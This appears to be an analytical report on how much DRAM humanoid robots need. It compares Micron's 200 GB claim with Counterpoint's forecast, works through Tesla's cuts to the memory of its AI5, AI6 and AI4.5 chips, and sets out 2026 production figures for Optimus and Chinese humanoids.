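The range for June comes from Micron's figures, which are hard to reconcile. In that call Mehrotra also said that cars at L2+ and above have over five times the memory and storage of an average vehicle. Five times March's 16 GB is 80 GB, and ten times that is 800 GB per robot, more than the combined memory of six of the largest Jetson modules. The September figures give a much lower result. If an L4 car has 200 to 300 GB and an L2+ car has less than a tenth of that, the L2+ car has at most 20 to 30 GB, and a robot with ten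 times as much has at most 200 to 300 GB.

Micron probably meant the lower result. The fivefold ratio covers flash storage as well as DRAM, and flash may account for most of the difference between an average car and an L2+ car. On this reading, the June and September statements make the same claim. The figures for L4 cars, which fell from 300 to 200 GB, are also compatible because Micron gave both as minimums, but the change shows how loosely the company defines the car it uses for comparison.

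### What the figure of 200 GB rests on

None of these statements refers to a particular robot or AI model. In March, Mehrotra argued that a humanoid needs a great deal of memory because it needs a computer as powerful as a Level 4 self-driving car's. Nvidia's robot computers support this argument only weakly, because Thor exceeds its predecessor Orin far more in computing speed than in memory.

In March, Micron named "smart cabin" features, along with driver assistance, as reasons for the growth in automotive memory. Some of the DRAM in an L4 car therefore probably serves passenger screens and entertainment, which a robot does not have. But a robot has to use its hands and work out how to pick up objects such as a wet glass, which a car does not.

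Gasgoo developed this second argument in June to explain the tenfold difference. An L2+ car performs a few tasks, such as lane keeping and emergency braking, on marked roads with common rules. A humanoid has to process data from hundreds of sensors, understand instructions, keep its balance and use its hands in homes and warehouses not designed for robots. It also has to build its own map of each place and keep learning there.

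These are good reasons for a robot to need a more capable AI model than an L2+ car, but they do not establish a factor of ten, because Gasgoo does not say how many gigabytes any of them requires. By the earlier estimate, sensors and balance control together need less than 2 GB. Gasgoo also mentions vibration and temperature changes, which affect how sturdy the chips must be but not how many gigabytes the robot needs. Finally, Gasgoo applies Micron's factor to "overall storage requirements", while Mehrotra spoke of memory.

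Only the AI model and its record of recent events are therefore large enough to fill 200 GB. A model of 100 billion parameters, the most that Vishwanathan and colleagues expect robots to need, would fill it at 16 bits per parameter. But Jetson Thor could read 200 GB only 1.4 times a second, so the robot would also need much faster memory or a mixture-of-experts model. Both are possible by the end of the decade. Micron's figure thus depends on robot computers that are larger than those on sale in 2026 and different in kind.

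Micron also has a commercial interest in predicting high demand for memory. It made these statements on calls with investors, where it was also explaining its plans to spend tens of billions of dollars on new factories. A large new market at the end of the decade would make that spending look safer, because the factories will still need orders if data centres buy less. SK Hynix, which has the same interest, also predicted heavy demand from robots, according to TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix*.

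Memory makers have information that outsiders lack, since customers discuss new products with them long before launch. Mehrotra said in September that several makers of physical AI were testing samples of Micron's next products. The Korea Daily's *humanoid memory market* (2026) identifies these products as LPDDR6, the successor to the memory in today's robots. Kwon reports that SK Hynix is developing memory with Nvidia for Jetson Thor. Micron may therefore have seen designs for robots with 200 GB, but it has not named one, and a customer testing a new type of chip may still plan to put only 32 GB in each robot.

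Press reports made the September statement sound firmer than it was. TechSpot's *Micron says robots will keep RAM prices high* (2026) reported that each humanoid would need "at least around 200GB" and that Micron expected physical AI and humanoids to become a bigger source of demand than data centres. In 鲍's transcript, Mehrotra called physical AI a potentially important source of demand by the end of the decade, but did not rank it above data centres. TechRadar's *'Robots could need 200GB+ of DRAM'* gave 2030 as the date for the 200 GB figure. Mehrotra's date was for demand from all physical AI, including cars, and he did not say when a typical humanoid would have that much memory.

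### Counterpoint's forecast of 11 October

Counterpoint forecast that humanoids would need a total of 8,300 Tbit of DRAM in 2026 and 172,000 Tbit in 2030, with the average per robot rising from 19 to 39 GB. The press reports did not include the number of robots, but dividing the total by the average gives it.

| | 2026 | 2030 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total DRAM, in terabits | 8,300 Tbit | 172,000 Tbit | 20.7 times |
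| Total DRAM, in petabytes | 1.04 PB | 21.5 PB | 20.7 times |
| Average DRAM per robot | 19 GB | 39 GB | 2.1 times |
| Implied number of robots | 55,000 | 551,000 | 10.1 times |

The reports describe the forecast's scope in two ways. The caption of Counterpoint's chart, which Kwon reproduces, limits the forecast to DRAM for the robot's "brain". The Korea Daily explains this as the computer that turns data from cameras, touch sensors and lidar (a laser-based distance sensor) into movement. Another Korean journalist, 권 (2026), describes the forecast as the DRAM demand of the whole humanoid industry in *4년 뒤 20배 폭증”…삼전닉스 '로봇 D램' 메모리 새 성장동력 떴다*.

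The difference is slight for the robot itself, because the small controllers in its joints need hardly any DRAM compared with the main computer. It matters more for data centres, because a forecast for robot brains leaves out the servers that train the models and make slower decisions for some robots. The caption is the better guide to the scope, since it comes from Counterpoint's own chart and dividing the total by the memory in each robot gives a plausible number of robots.

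Counterpoint's method is harder to judge, because Kwon and The Korea Daily pass on the firm's reasons for the growth, mainly larger AI models and more processing on the robot itself, but not how it reached its numbers. Counterpoint Research's *Core Intelligence of Humanoids Hinges on Computing Diversity* (2026), published in July, reviewed the AI models and chips in humanoids and the growing demand for computing on the robot. The firm may have started from the memory in each of those chips and estimated how many robots would use them. That would be sensible, but the result would depend heavily on the sales estimates.

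Counterpoint does not sell memory, so it gains less than Micron from a high figure, but it still has something to gain. It offered the July report to humanoid makers, chip designers and investors in these fields, who are likely to be more interested in a market forecast to grow twentyfold.

An average of 19 GB seems low next to the earlier estimate of 22 GB and the 32 GB modules that UBTech and Agile Robots have moved to. Memory usually comes in sizes such as 8, 16, 32 and 64 GB, so the average implies that many of the robots Counterpoint counted have 16 GB or less. If every robot had either 16 or 32 GB, about four in five would have 16 GB.

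Robots with so little memory can still be useful. The smallest published robot models take about 1 GB, and some humanoids may do little more than walk and repeat preprogrammed movements. According to Micron's March figures, the average PC has 16 GB, and makers recommend at least 32 GB for PCs that run AI agents. The average humanoid in Counterpoint's forecast would therefore have slightly more memory than the average PC in 2026, and slightly more than the 32 GB minimum in 2030.

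### The number of robots in the forecast

The 2026 total of 8,300 Tbit is 1,037,500 GB, enough for about 54,600 robots at 19 GB each. The 2030 total of 21.5 million GB is enough for about 551,000 robots at 39 GB each. Counterpoint may have rounded these averages, but that would make little difference. An average between 18.5 and 19.5 GB gives 53,000 to 56,000 robots for 2026, and one between 38.5 and 39.5 GB gives 544,000 to 558,000 for 2030.

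These numbers are based on the assumption that all the DRAM goes into robots built in the same year. In a shortage, manufacturers might buy memory well ahead, and fewer robots would then be finished that year. The forecast might also include spare parts. Neither seems likely to change the result much, and the number of humanoids in 2030 is too uncertain to justify an estimate more precise than "about half a million".

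TechSpot reports that outside estimates for 2030 range from 250,000 to 1.2 million humanoids a year, but does not name the forecasters behind those two figures. Counterpoint's implied number is a little below the middle of that range.

Most of the twentyfold growth comes from the number of robots, which rises tenfold over the four years, or about 78% a year. Memory per robot doubles, which is about 20% a year. If it stayed at 19 GB, the 2030 total would still be ten times that of 2026. Counterpoint's total could be far too low only if makers build many more robots than it forecasts, put much more memory in each, or both. Doubling the memory in each robot alone would raise the 2030 total to 43 PB, while building ten times as many robots alone would raise it to 215 PB.

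### Terabits and terabytes

快科技's *马斯克预判：人形机器人DRAM需求 或超过地球上所有应用* (2026), a Chinese report on Musk's post, makes Counterpoint's forecast look eight times as large by giving the totals in terabytes instead of terabits, as 8,300 TB and 172,000 TB. The Korean reports, The Korea Daily and 东方财富网's *人形机器人将成内存未来大客户！研究称五年内规模将增长约20倍* (2026), a Chinese report from two weeks earlier, all use terabits. The units are easy to confuse because 권 abbreviates terabits as "Tb", which differs from "TB" only in the case of one letter.

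Readers can detect the error from the number of robots but not from the growth rate. Both totals are wrong by the same factor, so the increase is still twentyfold.

| If the totals are in | Robots in 2026 | Robots in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Terabits | 55,000 | 551,000 |
| Terabytes | 437,000 | 4.4 million |

If the unit is terabytes, the industry would build 437,000 humanoids in 2026, more than the lowest outside estimate for 2030, and 4.4 million in 2030, nearly four times the highest estimate for that year. If the unit is terabits, the 2030 number falls within the range of outside estimates. The calculation does not depend on the four reports that agree on the unit, which would be fairly good evidence by themselves but may all have copied one press release.

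### The forecast compared with world output

The 2030 total of 21.5 PB is 0.04 to 0.05% of the 40 to 50 EB of DRAM that the industry makes in 2026. 快科技 puts world output at about 45 billion GB, or 45 EB, a year. At this rate, factories produce about 5 PB an hour and could make the memory for all the humanoids of 2030 in a little over four hours, and for those of 2026 in about 12 minutes.

Each CPU socket in Nvidia's Vera Rubin server racks has 1.5 TB of DRAM, the same amount as 38 of the robots Counterpoint forecasts for 2030. About 14,300 of these sockets would have as much DRAM as all 551,000 robots.

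The share will be even smaller by 2030 because DRAM output is growing. If output grew by 20% a year from 45 EB, a slower rate than Micron forecast for 2026, it would reach about 93 EB in 2030, and the robots' share would be 0.02%. The unit error makes little difference, since even 172,000 TB (172 PB) would be less than 0.4% of 2026 output.

### Why the two forecasts differ

Micron's figure of 200 GB per robot is five times Counterpoint's average for 2030 and more than ten times its average for 2026. The Korea Daily presents Micron's figure as a "similar outlook" to Counterpoint's, and both companies do expect robots to need more memory and the market to grow.

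东方财富网 attributes to Counterpoint's research both an average of 39 GB and a need for "hundreds of GB" of memory and storage per robot. Both can be true if the larger figure includes flash. For example, a robot with 39 GB of DRAM and a 256 GB flash drive has 295 GB in total. But readers who assume the larger figure is all DRAM will wrongly think that Counterpoint and Micron agree.

Dates explain part of the gap. Counterpoint's 39 GB applies to 2030, while Mehrotra gave no year for the 200 GB. In March he spoke of 20 years of growth in robotics, and in June of a cycle of demand that would begin late this decade and last for several more decades. If Counterpoint's average kept growing by 20% a year after 2030, it would reach 200 GB in about 2039. That is well within the period Mehrotra described, though nobody can forecast robot computers that far ahead with any confidence.

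The two companies' forecasts are also about different robots. Mehrotra compares his humanoid to a car that drives without human supervision, so he presumably means a robot that can work alone in a house or a factory. Counterpoint's average covers the whole market, including robots with simple tasks and small computers.

Micron could be right about the best robots of 2030 and Counterpoint about the average one. If one humanoid in eight had 200 GB that year and the other, cheaper robots had 16 GB, the average would be 39 GB, and about 69,000 robots would have the memory that Micron describes. If the cheaper robots had 32 GB instead, one in 24 could have 200 GB with the same average.

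Cost gives makers a reason to keep most robots near the lower figure. SemiAnalysis' *Where Does a Robot Think* points out that a language model's users bring their own screens, while a robot's manufacturer has to pay for each unit's body and computer before selling it. Developers therefore build models to fit what the robot's computer can run. The 161 GB difference between the two forecasts would cost about $2,450 per robot at the average DRAM price in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia's 32 GB T3000 shows that makers are already concerned about this cost.

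That argument weakens if memory becomes cheap again. At the old prices of 20 to 30 cents per gigabit, the same 161 GB would cost between $260 and $390, and a maker might add it to leave room for future software. The current high prices benefit Micron, but they also make its forecast for robots less likely to come true soon.

Counterpoint's figure is better for estimating total demand in 2030 because it is an average for a stated year, and total demand is the average multiplied by the number of robots. It also fits the computers that robot makers were choosing in 2026. Micron's 200 GB is more useful as a high case. If each of the 551,000 robots had 200 GB, the total for 2030 would be 110 PB, or about a quarter of one per cent of the DRAM made in 2026.

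## Tesla cuts the memory in its robot chips, October and November 2026

On 1 October 2026, the day after Micron predicted that humanoids would need more than 200 GB, Musk announced that Tesla's next two chips for Optimus would have less memory than planned. AI6 went from 216 GB, close to Micron's figure, to 144 GB. AI5, which comes first, went from 144 GB to 72 GB, then back up to 96 GB a day later. In November Musk also cut the memory of AI4.5, a chip for cars.

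| Chip | Main use | Planned memory | New memory | Date of the change | Musk's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI5 | Optimus | 144 GB | 72 GB, then 96 GB | 1 and 2 October | Supply and cost |
| AI6 | Optimus and data centres | 216 GB | 144 GB | 1 October | Supply and cost |
| AI4.5 | Cars | 32 GB | 24 GB | 22 November | Price |

cnBeta's *马斯克先将特斯拉AI5芯片内存砍半 随后又上调至96GB* (2026) points out that the October figures come from Musk's posts on X, not from a Tesla specification sheet. They are still the most specific numbers available for a humanoid robot intended for mass production.

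### From Micron's allocation to the October cuts

Tesla had seemed well supplied in the summer. On the company's July earnings call, Musk complained about memory prices and thanked Micron for reserving a very large supply for Tesla on very reasonable terms. 李's *机器人也来“抢”芯片！特斯拉下调 AI5/AI6 存储规格，为 Optimus 量产让路* recounts these remarks but gives no figure for the amount. Tesla may also have other suppliers. In April, TrendForce's *Tesla AI5 Reportedly Uses SK hynix Memory, Samsung LPDDR5X* (2026) linked the AI5 prototype to both SK hynix and Samsung.

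Just over two months after the call, Musk said that cutting the memory per chip was the only way to get enough for Optimus production and would also save a lot of money. He was replying to a user who had calculated the memory needs of ten billion robots, according to IT之家's *马斯克：为推进Optimus机器人量产，特斯拉AI5芯片内存用量砍半* (2026). A fixed supply of memory is enough for more chips if each chip uses less. For example, 144 million GB is enough for one million AI5 chips at 144 GB each, 1.5 million at 96 GB or two million at 72 GB.

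Musk raised AI5 to 96 GB the next day because Tesla would otherwise have been the only company using the lowest-density version of LPDDR5. Tom's Hardware counted 12 memory packages on a sample of the chip. If the final version also has 12, each package would hold 12 GB in the original plan, 6 GB after the first cut and 8 GB after the correction. With the 6 GB packages, Tesla would have needed less memory but might have found it harder to buy during a shortage, because the maker would have had to set aside production for a single buyer and could not have sold any surplus to others.

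The correction also casts doubt on Musk's statement that halving the memory was the only way. A 96 GB chip uses a third more memory than a 72 GB one. Either Tesla could get more memory than the first post implied, or it accepted that it could build fewer robots with its supply.

Data centres are the main competitors for this memory. 박 (2026) reports in *메모리 부족에 옵티머스 '다이어트'…AI6 D램 216→144GB* that SK Hynix is mass-producing 192 GB LPDDR modules for Nvidia's Vera Rubin servers. Each module has as much memory as two AI5 chips. Robot makers have begun to ask for long-term supply contracts like those cloud companies have.

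### The car chip AI4.5

Tesla's newer cars run on AI4, which has 16 GB of memory per chip. On 22 April Musk told investors that an improved version, which became AI4.5, would have 32 GB and about 10% more computing power and bandwidth, and would enter production in mid-2027 (刘, 2026, *公开披露不足8个月，特斯拉AI4.5芯片项目被曝取消！中国车主仍在等待FSD*).

By November, Musk was writing that the existing computer, AI4, "costs twice as much now due to memory and storage price hikes", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla's AI4 computer now costs twice as much* (2026). He then announced that AI4.5 would have 24 GB of memory because "RAM is super expensive". At the average DRAM price in the third quarter, leaving out 8 GB would save about $120 per chip. SemiAnalysis found two chips in each AI4 computer, so the saving per car could be twice that.

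Musk added that 32 GB would have been hard to use anyway because bandwidth was limited. About ten days later, The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that he had abandoned AI4.5. According to *Tesla Scraps AI4.5 Self-Driving Chip as Memory Squeeze Bites* (Faisal, 2026), the two people said the chip could not move data fast enough after Tesla switched it to LPDDR5X, a faster version of LPDDR5, to save energy. Tesla has not confirmed the report.

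The cars will stay on AI4 for now. Tesla is studying how to adapt AI5 and AI6 for them, according to IT之家's *消息称因内存带宽问题，特斯拉取消AI4.5车载AI芯片* (2026). If it succeeds, its cars and robots will compete for the same chips and memory.

### Musk's argument about bandwidth

Musk expects the October cuts to have a negligible effect on Optimus. He argues that bandwidth limits the robot's performance more than capacity does, and that the bandwidth has not changed.

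The second part is easy to believe because each memory package has its own data lines to the processor, so 12 small packages can deliver data as fast as 12 large ones. Removing some packages would have reduced bandwidth, but the 96 GB version can keep all 12.

Tesla's experience with cars supports the first part. AI3, the computer before AI4, has an eighth of AI4's memory bandwidth, and Musk said this is why it cannot drive a car without supervision. Electrek (2026) quotes him as saying "memory bandwidth is the choke point". If The Information's report is correct, AI4.5 failed for the same reason.

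A comparison between AI4 and AI5 also favours Musk. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla AI5 taped out, Elon Musk shares first look at next-gen chip*, gives AI5 about nine times AI4's memory capacity and five times its bandwidth. As originally planned, AI5 would therefore have taken 1.8 times as long as AI4 to read its whole memory once. With the capacity cut to 96 GB, six times AI4's, it takes 1.2 times as long. The cut brings AI5's ratio of memory capacity to bandwidth close to that of AI4, which already drives Tesla's cars.

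But Tesla's plans before the cuts suggest that its engineers wanted more capacity than this balance allows. In April, Tesla planned to double the memory of its car chip while increasing bandwidth by only 10%. The extra memory would have been a waste of money if bandwidth were always the limit.

How much the cut matters to Optimus depends on the size of the robot's AI model. The cache, camera buffers and other software in the earlier estimate for a 2026 humanoid take about 8 GB. If Optimus needs the same, the rest of the memory could hold models of these sizes:

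| Memory | Largest model at 16 bits per parameter | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 GB (AI5, 1 October) | 32 billion parameters | 64 billion | 128 billion |
| 96 GB (AI5, 2 October) | 44 billion | 88 billion | 176 billion |
| 144 GB (AI5 as planned, AI6 now) | 68 billion | 136 billion | 272 billion |
| 216 GB (AI6 as planned) | 104 billion | 208 billion | 416 billion |

Today's published robot models have 8 billion parameters or fewer and fit easily in every version. A model of 100 billion parameters, the most that Vishwanathan and colleagues expect robots to need, would have fit in the original AI5 at 8 bits, but fits in the 96 GB version only at 4 bits. In tests by Xu and colleagues, 4-bit models departed further from the original movements than 8-bit models did.

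It is harder to say whether AI5 could run such a large model quickly, because its bandwidth is uncertain. Electrek puts AI4 at about 384 GB per second, and SemiAnalysis calculated 224 for each chip. Five times these figures gives AI5 between 1,120 and 1,920 GB per second, at least four times the bandwidth of Nvidia's Jetson Thor. If AI5 read each weight once per pass, it could run a model with 136 GB of weights, which would fill the original version, at most 8 to 14 times a second. It could run a model with 88 GB of weights, which would fill the 96 GB version, at most 13 to 22 times a second.

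At ten decisions a second, the larger model might therefore have been fast enough, in which case the cut would rule out a model that Tesla could have used. Musk's argument works better for a model like π0, which reads about twice its own size per decision. The robot would have room for such a model with 136 GB of weights, but could run it at only four to seven decisions a second, which is below the required speed.

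The argument fails for mixture-of-experts models, which read only some of their weights on each pass. AI5 could run a model with 100 GB of weights more than 100 times a second if each pass read only 10 GB, but the model would not fit in 96 GB of memory. The same problem arises if Optimus has to keep several models loaded for different tasks or store a long record of what it has seen.

The argument may be even weaker for AI6. According to Wccftech's *Tesla Pulls 2nm AI Chip Production Onto US Soil*, Tesla is giving more of that chip's area to SRAM, a small and very fast memory on the processor itself, to raise the effective bandwidth. Capacity becomes the limit sooner when a chip can read its data faster.

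Musk is therefore probably right about the first AI5 robots. A humanoid's software in 2026 needs about 22 GB, less than a quarter of the memory AI5 still has. The risk is later software. Manufacturers usually solder LPDDR in place, so an owner could not add memory when a larger model came out.

### What Tesla has not published

李 notes that Tesla has released no test results to support Musk's prediction. Tesla could run a simple test, comparing how well Optimus performs with 96 GB and with 144 GB using the same robot software. 박 expects a real answer only once the chips and the robot are in mass production.

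The estimates for AI5 depend on AI4's bandwidth, which is known only roughly. Musk has said that AI4 has eight times the bandwidth of AI3, but SemiAnalysis calculated about 3.3 times. The width of AI5's memory connection, which would help determine its bandwidth, was still undisclosed when Tom's Hardware examined the sample.

The number of chips in each robot matters more for estimates of memory demand. Musk's posts give the memory per chip, but 박 treats AI6's 144 GB as the memory of a whole robot. That is the simplest reading, but the AI4 computer in Tesla's cars has two chips, and cnBeta mentions that Musk has also compared a pair of AI5 chips with Nvidia's products. An Optimus with one AI5 would have 96 GB of DRAM, and one with two would have 192 GB, almost as much as Micron predicts for humanoids.

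Some AI5 chips will not go into robots. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw* reports that on 22 November Musk named Optimus and Tesla's AI training clusters as the first places the company would use the chip. Tesla's total orders of memory for AI5 will therefore exceed the demand from its robots.

### How price and supply change memory per robot

A million robots with one AI5 each would have needed 144 PB of DRAM under the original plan, 72 PB under the 1 October plan and 96 PB under the 2 October plan. The work Tesla wants Optimus to do did not change in those two days. A forecast based on 144 GB per robot would now be 50% too high, even if it had the right number of robots.

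High DRAM prices make such changes worthwhile. The 48 GB that Tesla removed from AI5 would cost about $730 at the average price in the third quarter of 2026. At the old prices of 20 to 30 cents per gigabit, it would have cost $77 to $115, and Tesla would have had much less reason to change the design. Tesla probably pays less than the average, given the terms Musk described in July.

Forecasts that multiply a fixed amount of memory by a number of robots don't account for this response. The error is likely to grow with the number of robots, because a very large robot industry would push up the price of memory. Its engineers would then have more reason to compress models, share them between robots through a data centre, or buy smaller chips. Micron's figure of 200 GB may be too high for this reason, since the two chips Tesla has announced for Optimus now have 96 and 144 GB.

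But the response has been modest so far. TrendForce's forecasts imply that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose roughly 80 to 90% between the first and third quarters of 2026, while Tesla cut AI5's memory by a third. If Tesla's prices rose at the same rate, the memory for each AI5 would cost about 20 to 30% more than before the increase, despite the cut. Tesla also kept about two and a half times as much memory as Counterpoint's average for 2030. If memory becomes cheap again, robot makers may add more of it, so a forecast based on the designs of late 2026 could be too low.

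Musk's supporters could even argue that the cuts are evidence of high demand. On this argument, the missing 48 GB is unmet demand, because Tesla wanted 144 GB per AI5 and could not get it. Musk's explanation in October fits this, because he put supply first. Telecompaper's *Nvidia adjusts Vera CPU design to address memory supply shortfalls* reports that TrendForce took a similar view when Nvidia reduced the LPDDR in its next Vera Rubin modules. TrendForce attributed that change to the limited supply that memory makers had provisionally allocated for 2027 and saw no sign of weaker demand.

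This is a good reason to think Tesla may eventually want more than 96 GB. But it conflicts with Musk's assurance that the cut will hardly affect Optimus. Tesla has little reason to pay for another 48 GB later unless the robot works better with it, in which case the cut will make the robot worse at its job.

Not all unmet demand turns into later orders. A robot built with 96 GB will probably keep 96 GB for its whole life, and Tesla's engineers will have to write software that fits in it. That would keep its robots' memory needs down for years, even after the shortage ends. Returning to the original plan would raise the memory per AI5 by only half, while estimates of how many humanoids the world will build differ by far more than that.

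## How many humanoid robots are being built, and how many are planned

Companies will probably build between 50,000 and 100,000 humanoid robots in 2026, nearly all of them in China. Tesla plans factories that could build 11 million a year, and Musk has predicted ten billion robots by 2040. Estimates of memory per robot differ only about tenfold, from Counterpoint's 19 GB for 2026 to Micron's 200 GB, so Musk's claim depends much more on how many robots are built.

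### Optimus production in 2026

Tesla does not publish how many Optimus robots it builds. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) summarises the best figures, which come from The Information. Tesla built a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter, while testing production in small batches, and several hundred a week in August. Managers wanted an automated line that could build more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year and about 20,000 a week eventually.

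From these figures, Tesla would build roughly 7,000 to 15,000 robots in the year, provided that The Information's sources are right and no design change has stopped the line. At 300 robots a week from August to December, it would build about 6,600. If output rose steadily from 300 to 1,000 a week over those months, it would build about 14,000. The range also includes a few hundred robots from earlier in the year.

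Most of these robots stay at Tesla for testing, training and data collection. Those that work in its factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. Tesla does not intend to sell this version, because the commercial one must meet stricter standards for durability and reliability. A robot that Tesla keeps adds as much to memory demand as one it sells. But Tesla does not plan to install AI5 until about April 2027, so the memory planned for that chip is little help in estimating how much the 2026 robots have.

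In its second-quarter update, Tesla reported that it had begun converting part of its factory in Fremont, California, where it used to build the Model S and Model X, and expected Optimus production later in the year. The August robots therefore probably came from a smaller line or from trials on the new one. Tesla announced in its third-quarter report of 21 October that production had begun on the high-volume line. According to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), the report described this stage as an "early ramp", left the space for Optimus capacity blank and gave no figures for the robot's output, orders or revenue.

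### Tesla's timetable and its record

The Fremont line is designed for a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. Musk said in October that Tesla had installed most of it but would need at least a year to reach that rate. A second line, in Texas, has a long-term planned capacity of 10 million a year, according to 胡 (2026) in *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*. That is about five times the number of cars Tesla currently delivers annually. On the July earnings call, Musk had said the Texas factory would build the next generation, Optimus 4, according to Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

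Little changed at Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December. 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026) reports that Musk expected large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027 and the first deliveries to other companies around the end of that year. Those robots would do dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial work, and robots for homes would come later. Tesla has also started building the Texas factory. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) rightly treats nearly all of this as targets.

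Even if Tesla meets its targets, it will not build a million robots in 2027. If its output grew by about 6% a week, from 1,000 robots a week at the start of the year to 20,000 at the end, it would build about 330,000 over the year. If it reached only 5,000 a week by December, the total would be about 130,000.

Tesla's earlier targets are a reason to expect fewer robots than it now plans. In early 2025 Musk aimed for 5,000 robots that year and about 50,000 in 2026. Tesla probably did not reach the 2025 target, according to techyes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*, and the estimate of 7,000 to 15,000 robots for 2026 is at most 30% of that year's target. Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Musk promised a million-robot production line by the end of 2026. Longport described the start of production before the end of 2026 as a delay from an earlier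 plan.

| Target | When Musk or Tesla set it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 robots in 2025 | Early 2025 | Probably missed |
| About 50,000 robots in 2026 | Early 2025 | Out of reach at reported output |
| A million-robot line by the end of 2026 | October 2025 | Mostly installed in October, running far below capacity |
| Over 1,000 robots a week by the end of 2026 | By September 2026 | No published result |
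| Deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | October 2026 | Unchanged |

Tesla's October 2025 target for installing the production line was roughly right, but its projections for finished robots were several times too high. A forecast of memory demand based on the capacity of Tesla's factories would also be too high.

### Shipments by Chinese companies

Chinese companies ship far more humanoids than Tesla builds, but the counts for the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. The first three figures below come from ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The fourth comes from a Chinese industry report described in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026).

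| Organisation | Robots counted | Shipments, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global, a research firm | Worldwide | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint | Worldwide | Over 22,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, a Chinese industry group | From Chinese companies | Over 30,000 |
| China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 | From China | Over 40,000 |

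They agree much more closely on China's share. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports that Smart Analytics Global put the share above 97%. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body also gave 97% when announcing the 40,000 figure. If both of the industry body's numbers are right, the world total was a little over 41,000, more than twice what Smart Analytics Global found.

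The counts probably differ partly because some firms include robots with a human upper body on wheels, while others require legs. The two research firms' counts are within about 15% of each other, and the Chinese industry groups have an incentive to report a large number. The industry groups may still be counting sales that foreign analysts miss, since more than 85% of the demand is in China.

AgiBot, based in Shanghai, and Unitree, based in Hangzhou, together have about three-quarters of the world market. Unitree led in 2025 with 5,500 humanoids, and AgiBot overtook it in the first half of 2026, according to China Money Network's *China’s Dominance in Humanoid Robot Shipments Propels Global Scale-Up* (2026). AgiBot built its 15,000th robot less than three months after its 10,000th, a rate of more than 20,000 a year. Those totals are for "embodied AI" robots, which can include machines that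 are not humanoids.

The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, including 5,168 from AgiBot, 4,200 from Unitree and 1,000 from UBTech, a Shenzhen company that makes humanoids for factories. China Money Network's figure for Unitree is 1,300 higher, which would put Unitree ahead of AgiBot as the market leader.

Growth is less disputed. Smart Analytics Global found that shipments rose 272% from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, and Counterpoint found a rise of nearly 300%. Both figures imply that companies shipped only 5,000 to 6,000 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2025.

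Counterpoint's count also fits the memory forecast it published in October, which implies about 55,000 robots for 2026. To reach that total after shipping 22,000 in the first half, companies would have to ship about 33,000 in the second, 50% more. If the Chinese figure of 40,000 for the first half is correct and shipments stay level, the year's total will be at least 80,000. A range of 50,000 to 100,000 covers both cases.

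These counts may leave out most of Tesla's robots, because robots that a company keeps for itself do not usually count as shipments. All companies outside China account for three per cent of the 19,100 robots counted, or fewer than 600. Tesla alone may have built that many in the second quarter, at a few dozen a week. Including all of Tesla's 2026 output would add at most 15,000 to the world total.

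### Gears and other parts

A humanoid's joints need actuators, which combine a motor with gears and sensors. Many actuators contain a harmonic reducer, a compact gear that turns the fast rotation of a small motor into slow, strong movement. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in its account of the December meeting that a million Optimus robots would need 14 million of these gears, about six times the world's current output.

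That implies 14 gears per robot and a world output of about 2.3 million gears a year. If Tesla bought all of them, leaving none for industrial robots, it could build about 167,000 Optimus robots a year. The faster of the two scenarios for 2027 would need twice the world's present output, and the Texas factory at full capacity would need 60 times the present output.

Tesla intends to make many parts itself. Musk told shareholders that its new machines cut some gears more than ten times as fast as existing methods, with micrometre precision, according to a transcript of the meeting. If those machines work reliably, today's gear output will matter less, but Tesla will have to build a gear industry as well as a robot factory.

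Gears are only one of the supply problems. On the July call, Musk said that "with Optimus, there is no supply chain", whereas Tesla could buy car wheels, mirrors and windscreens from existing suppliers (AllMind transcript). Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and the scarcest one determines how many robots Tesla can finish. If each part independently had a 99.99% chance of being available and free of defects, only 37% of robots would have a complete set of good parts.

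Chinese companies are in a stronger position. China Money Network reports that they buy more than 90% of their key parts within China and that Unitree develops all its core components itself. Their shipments show that suppliers can already support tens of thousands of humanoids a year, but the same suppliers may not be able to support millions or make parts that meet Tesla's requirements for strength and dexterity.

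Chip supply could also limit production. At the December meeting, Musk argued that the existing semiconductor industry cannot support Optimus's long-term growth. Tesla and SpaceX are planning a chip factory called Terafab, with mass production due in 2028. In October, Tesla had already cut the memory for its AI5 chip so that its memory supply would cover more robots.

### Hands and reliability

Tesla's engineers consider the hand one of the hardest parts of the robot. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that the hand's custom gears still raise concerns about reliability. Musk said the fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects but also survive constant wear, since they cannot heal as human skin does. A month earlier, The Information had found the same weakness, along with misaligned parts on the assembly line and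 suppliers that could not maintain quality at higher volumes.

A robot without good hands can walk, carry boxes and perform on stage, but most of the factory work Musk describes requires grasping and assembling things. Tesla could probably build simpler robots sooner, but it has chosen the harder design because a robot with capable hands could do many more jobs.

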